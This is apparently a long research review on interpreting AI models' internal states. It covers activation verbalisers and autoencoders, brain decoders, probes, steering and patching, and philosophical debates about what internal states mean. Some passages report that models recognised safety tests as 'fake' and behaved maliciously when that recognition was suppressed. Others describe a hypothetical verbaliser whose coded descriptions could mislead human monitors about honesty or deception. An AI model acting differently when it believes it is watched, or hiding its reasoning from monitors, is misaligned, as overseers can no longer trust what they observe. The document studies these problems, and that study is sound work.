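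When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to introspect deeply while counting to five, it wrote only the numbers, but the J-lens also returned "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes returned "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed those representations, models sometimes behaved maliciously where they had not before. These findings are useful support for the NLA results because the J-lens is a fixed matrix and cannot detect benchmarks on its own.

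However, the lens returns single tokens, which someone still has to interpret. The token "fake" might refer to the whole scenario or to an invoice mentioned in it. Many concepts also take more than one token to name.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations their lens finds work somewhat like a global workspace. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities to the human workspace, discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests. The comparison implies that the lens may be unable to put much of a model's processing into words.

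### Text from brain recordings

The best-known brain decoder of this kind also relies on a language model. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) had three volunteers each listen to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. They fitted a model that predicts a person's brain activity from the words the person is hearing. When the program decodes a new scan, an early GPT model proposes possible next words, the fitted model predicts the brain activity each would cause, and the program keeps the candidates whose predicted activity best matches the scan.

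The result is usually a loose paraphrase. When a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Measured word for word, more than 90% of the output was wrong. But for 72% to 82% of the test story, depending on the volunteer, the output was closer in meaning to the original than chance would predict. For comparison, the language model also generated text without any brain data, a control that translators of activations need too.

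The decoder worked only with the volunteers' cooperation. Decoders trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, and volunteers could defeat their own decoder by counting or naming animals in their heads. Tang and Huth (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, have since cut a new person's time in the scanner to about an hour, which they can spend watching silent films. This helps people who cannot understand speech, but they still have to pay attention.

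In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded what people saw rather than what they heard. Six volunteers watched more than 2,000 short videos. From their brain scans, a linear decoder predicted the numbers that a language model would compute for a caption of each video. The program then built a caption word by word, keeping changes that brought the caption's numbers closer to the prediction. The finished captions identified the right video out of 100 about half the time. When volunteers recalled a video without watching it, the best results were around 40%.

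Implanted electrodes come closer to reading exact words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked four people with severe paralysis to imagine saying sentences. A decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. It also picked up some number words while participants silently counted shapes on a screen, though nobody had asked them to say the numbers in their heads. Cooperation is therefore a weaker safeguard for someone with an implant than for someone in a scanner. Kunz and colleagues tested a remedy in which the decoder stayed off until the user imagined an unusual password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

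These teams knew what their volunteers had heard, seen or agreed to imagine, so they could score the output. Researchers who use an NLA to find out what a model is thinking have no known answer to compare its output with.

### What the translator already knows

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether verbalisers need the target's activations. Researchers had often tested verbalisers on questions such as what currency a country uses, with activations taken while the target read the country's name. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the original text. On Llama, the copy and the trained verbaliser that activation oracles build on both answered 64% correctly. On Ministral, the copy scored 68% and the verbaliser 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model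 to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as verbalisation on most of the questions.

A good score on such a test shows only that the activations preserve the text. To test whether a verbaliser can also report what a model knows, Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about fictional people and checked whether a verbaliser that had never encountered them could report those facts. It gave the right country of origin 72% of the time when the countries were typical of the people's names. But it had apparently been guessing from the names, since its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when the people and the facts were pure fantasy.

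They also reversed the arrangement, so that the verbaliser had the fantasy facts and the target did not. A faithful translation should then have contained none of those facts, but the verbaliser gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time and the right country 12%. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of these matches would be luck, but the invented names could only have come from the verbaliser.

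Karvonen and colleagues replied with a version of the shuffled test that used oracles with broader training. The oracles were right about 14% of the time on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained model, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. This shows that oracles can extract some facts that exist only in the target's weights. The scores are low, but the facts may be hard to find. Linear probes scored only 25% in a related test by Li and colleagues.

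In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the descriptions contained information that Qwen did not report when asked directly. That information was also in the text, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could answer far more accurately from the text alone. The verbaliser may also have worked out some of the answers itself, as in Anthropic's Irish example.

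### Confabulated detail

NLAs often invent details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the target model was reading. For example, one passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, and then gave two other names. Even so, another model using these NLAs' descriptions picked the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

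These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat, because a correct statement about what the target expects to come next would count as unsupported if the text had not reached that point. This does not explain the three names given for one singer.

A false description can help to rebuild an activation if it lets the reconstructor identify which activation it came from. Šekrst and Geld (2026) therefore argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction cannot establish that a description is faithful. Denamganaï (2026) proved a version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*. If a verbaliser swapped "honest" and "deceptive" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction scores would stay the same, but human readers would be misled whenever either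 word appeared.

Real NLAs do not seem to use such a perverse code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Yet the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, and in the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, it rose as reconstruction improved.

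Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. But the judging model can check only claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about what the model being described is thinking. After this training, an NLA's accuracy about the text is a poorer guide to its accuracy about that model's thinking.

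### Invented reasons

Explanations of why a model did something are harder to check than names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and it produced a story about choosing a memorable brand name. They consider such stories harder to spot in an oracle than in an NLA, because the question gives the oracle material for a story. Sensible explanations may also be invented. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge look for plausible solution methods in NLA descriptions of a model answering maths problems without written working, but a verbaliser that recovered the problem and the answer could often supply a plausible method by itself.

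A stricter test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. In Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Gemma misread code that picks a random number. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Opus did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into labelled components) than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

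Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may not contain this information, because none of their improvements helped an NLA detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Denamganaï's results suggest that the activations do contain it, at least for hints. A linear probe could detect from the activations of two models whether a hint had caused the answer, even though the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

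Denamganaï also asked a language model to choose between a true account of a conversation and fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect. The model scored between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation. When it read the NLA's description instead, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Oracles scored 19% on the same test.

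### Making translations more reliable

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles are often too vague to be proved wrong, and invent details when asked to be specific. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think some of the poor results come from how people use the oracles. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". But the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" still distinguished flattery from other responses with an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues also wrote new training questions about the later part of a model's reasoning, choosing ones that would be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. Training on these questions produced the largest single improvement they found, though their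 oracles still hallucinate frequently.

Repetition also helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, and they trust broad themes more than specific details. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases passed the filter. Requiring agreement removes random errors, but it would help less with a verbaliser that guesses a person's country from their name, because the verbaliser would probably make the same guess all ten times.

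## Whether the system uses what a decoder finds

Suppose researchers could record every nerve fibre that runs from a person's eye to the brain. They could train a classifier to tell which of ten photographs the person was looking at, because everything the person sees of a photograph passes along those fibres. But the retina, where the fibres start, does not recognise anything; it sends signals to other parts of the brain that do. The classifier would show only that the retina carries information about the photograph.

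### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have often treated successful decoding as a sign of what a brain region represents. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, researchers who can decode information from patterns of neural activity have "strong evidence about what information those patterns represent". Here, a representation is a state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Ritchie and colleagues think the dictum is false, but they also set out the best case for it.

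If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, some other part of the brain must be able to read those patterns. A neuron receives signals from many others, gives some of them more weight and responds to the total. A linear classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum. So if a linear classifier can extract a piece of information from a region, a single neuron probably could too, which suggests that the region holds the information in a form the rest of the brain can use. Neuroscientists distrust more flexible classifiers because they might extract information that no neuron could.

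The argument partly deals with the example of the retina. A cat can appear at any size, in any position and in any light, so no weighted sum of retinal signals will reliably pick out cats. Much of what the visual system does is convert those signals into a form where a weighted sum is enough. But a linear classifier could still use retinal signals to tell ten fixed photographs apart, and that would not mean the retina recognises them.

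A linear classifier will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, a classifier can detect the tilt of a set of stripes from activity in the primary visual cortex, where cells respond to tilt, but nobody is sure which signal it uses. Cells that respond most strongly to the same tilt are grouped in columns, and a typical voxel is too coarse to separate neighboring columns. The classifier might rely on small irregularities in how voxels sample the columns, on a large-scale bias in how the region maps the visual field, or on activity caused by the edges of the striped patch.

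Higher decoding accuracy also does not identify the region that matters. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study that decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5, even though V5 is specialised for motion. Most cells in V5 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. A failure to decode information does not show that the information is absent. In macaques, fMRI decoders could not tell one face from another in a region where single-neuron recordings show that cells distinguish faces well.

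Some researchers look for a link between what can be decoded and how people behave. In one experiment, volunteers judged shapes while a scanner recorded activity in two brain regions. The shape's category could be decoded from both, but in the lateral occipital cortex this worked only on trials where the volunteer answered correctly. This suggests that the answers depended on that region, but a region can also carry information that merely correlates with what another region uses. Ritchie and colleagues prefer studies that use a psychological model to predict behaviour, though they do not claim that even these settle whether the brain uses the decoded information. Several such studies have found that people categorise an object faster when the brain activity it evokes lies further from the classifier's boundary between categories, as a standard theory of decision-making implies.

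The dictum seems to be false as a claim about strong evidence. Decoding is still useful, because a region cannot use information it does not have.

### Probes that read unused information

In language models, too, a decoder can find information in places where the model makes little use of it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. But when the researchers changed the activations, the effect was concentrated around layer 5, which could not have been predicted from the probe's identical scores across layers.

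*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare what a probe relied on with what the model used. Changing the components that only the probe relied on altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Some components affected both, but the probe's weights did not show which ones.

Part of the explanation is statistical. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that ordinary unregularised fitting tends to choose badly among them. If directions vary independently of one another, the probe's weight on each is

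weight = c / (v + λ)

where c is the direction's covariance with the label, v is how much activations vary along it, and λ is the penalty on large weights. Suppose the model uses a direction with v = 1 and c = 0.5. Along another direction, which the model ignores, activations hardly vary (v = 0.001), and chance gives it a covariance of 0.003 in the sample. With no penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 3. The probe still decodes well, because the ignored direction varies too little to affect its score much. But anyone who pushes an activation along the probe's weights will push it six times as far in the ignored direction as in the one that matters. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.45 and 0.03. In the experiments, probes with a well-chosen penalty mostly did identify directions that changed the model's output.

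### Removing, adding and swapping

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to interfere with it.

Ablation removes the direction. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (u·h)u

In the earlier two-number example, the probe read only the first number, which was 3 or 2 for true statements and 1 or 0 for false ones. Ablation sets that number to zero, which was already its value for one of the false statements. The model might then treat every statement as false, rather than having no information about truth. Researchers therefore often replace the number with its average, which is 1.5 here.

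If a model can no longer tell true statements from false ones after a direction is removed from its activations, it needed something in that direction. It may have used the same direction for several other things too, and removing a large part of an activation can break a model. The usual precautions are to remove random directions for comparison and to check that the model still writes coherently. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, since the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

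Steering adds the direction instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. If adding a "true" direction makes the model endorse falsehoods, the direction can affect what the model says. But the model may not normally rely on that direction, because the intervention could bypass the process it usually uses. The strength also matters, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

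Swapping states, which AI researchers call activation patching or an interchange intervention, allows a more specific prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both don't. One hypothesis is that it works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers can test this as follows:

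1. Run the network on objects whose first pair matches, and save the activation.
2. Run it again on objects whose first pair does not match.
3. During the second run, replace only the part of the activation that supposedly records whether the first pair matches, using the saved value.
4. Check whether the network's answer reverses, as it should if the hypothesis is right.

The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy. In a network trained on this puzzle, researchers found no individual units that behaved as the hypothesis required. The test succeeded when they used directions spanning many units, chosen by a procedure that searches for whichever directions make the swaps work.

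Swaps are the most informative of the three tests because they use values the network itself produced and predict a particular answer that a general breakdown would not usually produce.

### States the model never enters

Even swapping values between two natural activations can create an activation that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues suppose that a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. Combining the first number from (1,0) with the second from (0,1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1,1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also examined three common methods in real models, and all three produced activations unlike the natural ones.

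The researchers also built a tiny network in which steering gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Each activation has four numbers and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The network answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. To steer the network, they subtracted the average B activation from the average A activation and added the difference to each B activation.

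| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering worked in both cases, but in the first it worked through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. A researcher who saw only the answers would think the experiment had shown how the network recognises A. When Grant and colleagues moved the steered activations back into the range spanned by the natural A activations, the network stopped answering "A". This check is not decisive, because the midpoint between the two natural A activations also gets the answer "B".

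An unnatural state can also cause errors that the experiment doesn't detect. In an extended version of the network, the same steering produces "A" in one context and a third answer, "C", in another, where no natural B activation would have produced "C". Researchers would have to test every context to rule out such errors.

An unnatural state is harmless if later layers don't use the part of the activation that has gone out of range, because the model then computes what it would have computed anyway. Grant and colleagues also added a term to the search procedure that favors swapped activations that resemble natural ones. In a seven-billion-weight Llama model, this brought the activations closer to normal with no loss of accuracy. They say smaller departures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. They want researchers to report how far their interventions depart from natural states, which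 seems a reasonable minimum.

### Brain lesions and a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have cruder versions of these tests. A lesion (damage to brain tissue) resembles ablation, and electrical stimulation resembles steering. When researchers stimulated small clusters of V5 cells that respond most to one direction of motion, monkeys more often reported seeing motion in that direction. This is better evidence about V5's role than the decoding scores, which favoured the primary visual cortex. Swapping has no real equivalent, because nobody can record the full state of a brain region and write it back.

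Lesions are especially hard to interpret because strokes and injuries do not follow the boundaries of brain regions, and other parts of the brain may take over the lost function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided these complications by studying a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and treated three early video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

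"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games and not others. The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and each game happens to need a different mix of these operations. A neuroscientist with comparable results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

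Recordings from the chip were misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as a visual neuron's might, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of the whole chip in six signals. One followed the chip's clock and another followed whether it was reading or writing memory. The clock and memory access are important parts of how the chip works, but finding these signals explained little about how it computes.

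The study shows that a causal effect is limited evidence of what a part does, because a part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it, just as a fuse is necessary for a radio to play jazz. It does not show that causal experiments in general are hopeless. Jonas and Kording only watched the games start up, and they think lesions would be more informative if the chip could perform a single operation repeatedly. They also say that the right hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test. For example, someone who suspected that a group of transistors stored a number during addition could copy the group's state from one run into another and see whether the sum changed.

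A brain also differs from this chip in ways that could make removing parts more or less informative. It has far more redundancy, so removing one cell will usually have no effect, but its regions are probably more specialised than the chip's transistors.

### Finding any computation in any object

All these experiments depend on a mapping, a rule for translating physical states into meaningful ones, such as "the first pair matches". The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that one can find any computation in any ordinary object, given enough freedom in choosing the mapping.

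Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock also goes through physical states as it warms, cools and is jostled by air, and these never repeat exactly. We can call the first four r1, r2, r3 and r4, and define "A" as "r1 or r3" and "B" as "r2 or r4". Under this definition the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, so it has run the program. John Searle argued similarly that almost any physical system can be interpreted as following almost any program. Schweizer gives hurricanes, digestion and the motion of the planets as examples. Both philosophers were attacking the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, since it would seem to imply that rocks have minds.

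The usual reply is that the rock does none of the computing. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* illustrates this with a list of whole numbers. The number 1 can stand for a program's first step, 2 for its second, and so on, so by Putnam's standard the list runs the program. But the mapping only lists the steps, and whoever writes it must already know them.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, made two more specific objections. The first is that Putnam's states are arbitrary combinations of physical states that have nothing in common. The second is that the rock matches only what the program did, whereas a real computer would also have gone on to the state the program specifies if it had received a different input or been in a different state. Chalmers also proposed that a program's state should have separate parts, each corresponding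 to a separate part of the physical system, which makes an accidental match much harder.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time any open system goes through the sequence of steps a program takes on one particular input. This may be a problem for theories of consciousness that focus on what actually happens in a system. It matters less for decoding, because saying that a model uses a state means that the model would have behaved differently if the state had been different.

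Swapping experiments test this, but they are still vulnerable to Putnam's argument if the mapping is unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm that solves it. Every swap will then give the result the algorithm predicts.

The proof assumes that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that for any possible answer, some activation would produce it. A complicated enough mapping can therefore do the computing itself, as with the list of numbers. It can recover the inputs behind both activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer.

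Sutter and colleagues found that they could learn such mappings in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on a task about two people, say Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. If Kristi then gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm first works out the order in which the names recur. With a flexible non-linear mapping, swaps agreed with this algorithm 100% of the time in untrained models, whose weights were still random. Those models could not do the task, so they could hardly have been using the algorithm.

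### Limits on the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. With a linear mapping, the 410-million-weight model came close to perfect agreement only after it was fully trained and could do the task. This is closer to what we would expect if the test were detecting something in the model. Linear readouts also work surprisingly well in language models generally, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that this is because of the models' architecture.

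But some networks store information in non-linear forms. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that stored a symbol's position in the size of an activation and its identity in the direction. A linear mapping would miss this. Researchers may overlook real mechanisms if they allow only linear mappings, but may find mechanisms that don't exist if they drop that restriction. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and acknowledge that they have no principled way to resolve it.

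Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some can link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In a grammar task, one such mapping let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The swaps had the predicted effect, even though the model had not been using gender to choose the verb.

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They are willing to accept that a network implements any algorithm that can be mapped onto it, because the mapping provides a way of controlling the network, but they deny that every such mapping explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour in cases beyond those used to find it. For example, a child who solves the matching puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing two results should also be able to solve it with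 shapes and arrows. They cite work on a language model that judged whether a price fell between two numbers. Variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether the model would still be right when the currency changed.

This seems the better reply, because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how a network must store information. Sutter and colleagues' own results support it. A non-linear mapping they tested failed on people's names that were not in its training data, though their mappings did work on new examples made from familiar names. Researchers therefore need to hold out whole names, much as they hold out whole topics when testing a probe.

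Researchers can also repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights, much as they use control tasks to check a probe. Sutter and colleagues note that even standard methods sometimes beat chance on such networks. Their own method reached 80% accuracy with a small untrained network on the matching puzzle, so the same score on a trained network would mean little.

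## What gives an internal state its meaning

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that makes it answer "Paris" when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is. Swapping experiments can confirm that the model uses this direction, but the direction might be a belief about a tower or only a link between two names that often occur together. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about. They have long disagreed about whether a complete record of what is inside a person would be enough to determine the content of that person's states.

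### Brain writing

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, imagines Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are mediocre and be acting out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him to their faults. If he is being loyal, he will never admit it, so his behaviour won't reveal which explanation is true. Most people still feel that he has one belief or the other. A neuroscientist might hope to find out by learning how Sam's brain stores the beliefs he admits to, then using the same code to read any belief he is hiding. Researchers reason similarly when they train a probe on statements whose status they know and apply it to a statement they doubt.

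Dennett found the idea tempting but suspected that it was incoherent, though he admitted that he had no proof. He set six conditions for anything that deserved the name of brain writing:

1. The code has a grammar, so that someone who learns it from known beliefs can read new ones.
2. Different sentences in the code correspond to different physical states.
3. An instrument could detect those differences in practice.
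4. The decoded sentences mostly fit what the person says and does, and what everyone knows.
5. Something in the brain reads the sentences and uses them to produce action.
6. The sentences are mostly consistent with one another.

An accurate decoder could fail several of these criteria. Researchers found nerve signals in locusts that accurately encode the position of the wings, but the insects flew just as well when random input replaced the signals. A code might also give the exact tension of a person's eye muscles without recording a belief, because people do not ordinarily have beliefs about their eye muscles.

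Anyone who could read the brain's code should also be able to write in it. Dennett imagines a neuroscientist rewiring the brain of Tom, an only child, to insert the belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any siblings, he mentions the brother. The friend then asks the brother's name. Tom may be baffled and take it all back, or insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Either way, he has not acquired the belief. To give it to him, the neuroscientist would have to add indefinitely many other beliefs that fit with it. When Dennett retold the story for Big Think, he added that Tom might invent the missing details, such as that the brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, sometimes do this.

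AI researchers have since tried something similar. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its output also included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change had affected more than one sentence. But it did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". By Dennett's standard, the model had gained only some of the beliefs it needed. However, GPT-J was weak by present standards, and its beliefs about towers may have been patchy before the change.

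Dennett also doubted that a brain could store a sentence for every belief. A person believes that salt is good on potatoes, that tweed coats are not made of salt, that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, and so on without limit. The brain must work out most of these when it needs them, from a smaller store. But to do that, it needs information about which stored sentences are relevant. If that information also consists of sentences, something else has to look them up, which raises the same problem. So some information has to be built into the way the brain operates, with no stored sentence to read.

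Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the activations would hold the active attitudes and the weights would hold the dispositional ones. A complete record of a language model's activations would therefore leave out almost everything the model believes but is not currently thinking about.

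### Interpreting a whole person

Dennett's own account of belief does not require any brain writing. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predict that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable and we could not easily predict its behaviour as well in another way, Dennett counts the thing as having those beliefs and desires. In another essay, he gives the example of a programmer who says that a face-recognition program "normally assumes that faces are symmetrical". The programmer is describing how the whole program behaves, so it would be a mistake to search the code for a point at which the program makes this assumption.

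The general view is called interpretationism. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that it defines beliefs and desires in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. As on the dispositionalist view, internal states are at most evidence of belief.

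Sam's case is a problem for interpretationists, who seem to have to say that there is no fact about which belief he has if loyalty and blindness explain everything he would ever do equally well. Ned Block raised another problem in 1981 by imagining a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. It could converse as well as a person, but few people would credit it with beliefs once they knew how it worked. Both cases suggest that the internal mechanism matters, even if no single part of it is the belief.

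Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, gave a different reason to doubt that anyone could read beliefs off a brain one at a time. Suppose a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, sails past and a friend says "Look at that handsome yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with one mast in a different position. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use "yawl" to mean what others mean by "ketch". To decide, we have to consider the friend's eyesight, the view, and what else the friend says about boats. Davidson thought all interpretation works like this. We figure out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings together, and choose the account that makes most sense of the person. The idea that a belief has its content only as part of a large network of other beliefs is called holism.

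Davidson concluded in 1970 that no strict laws connect brain states with beliefs. Under a strict law, anyone in a certain brain state would have a certain belief, without exception. But we might later learn something about the person that made a different belief more reasonable to attribute, and physics has no corresponding standard of reasonableness. Davidson still held that every mental event is a physical event, and that two people could not differ mentally without differing physically.

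Davidson's argument leaves room for decoding, because he allowed rough generalisations between the mental and the physical, and a probe that is right 95% of the time relies on nothing stronger. Geologists and biologists also manage without exceptionless laws. But the argument gives a reason to expect a decoder to fail when the rest of a person's beliefs are unusual. Holism also explains why a single reading should carry little weight when it conflicts with everything else we know about someone.

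David Lewis approached the same task with more evidence than Davidson, whose interpreter had only behaviour to go on. In a 1974 reply, which Chalmers quotes at length, Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl if we knew everything about him as a physical system and nothing else. His solution relied on general principles about people, for example that they mostly believe what their evidence supports and mostly act in ways that serve their desires, given their beliefs. Brain recordings can help, but they do not replace these principles.

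Lewis said that this was not a "real-life task", because nobody has that much information about a person. Chalmers points out that we nearly have that much about an AI model. His proposed version starts from the model's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. It would aim to produce a "thought log" of the model's attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

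Such a log has to record whole propositions and the model's attitude to each. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active would not show whether a model was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even with the complete proposition, the model might want it to be true, expect it to be true, or only be supposing it. Most existing methods find concepts, and those that find propositions are better suited to beliefs than to goals. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

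### The same insides, different beliefs

Lewis's interpreter knows about Karl's insides, but an influential argument from the 1970s implies that these would not be enough. It appears in Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, which came out in the same 1975 volume as Dennett's paper. Putnam imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different liquid. This liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a complicated chemical that he abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, an Englishman called Oscar says "water is wet", and so does his double on Twin Earth. Their internal states are the same. Yet Oscar is talking about H2O and his double is talking about XYZ. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two could not really be physical duplicates, but philosophers generally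 treat this as a defect of the example and not of the argument.)

Putnam wrote about the meanings of words, and other philosophers extended his conclusion to beliefs. Oscar believes that there is water in the sea, but his double does not, because there is no water in his sea and he has never encountered any. The view that content depends partly on a person's surroundings is called externalism.

Tyler Burge gave a more ordinary example in 1979. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction, so he seems to have had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the man growing up with the same physical history in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His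 brain would be in the same state when he spoke to the doctor, but he would have a true belief about something other than arthritis.

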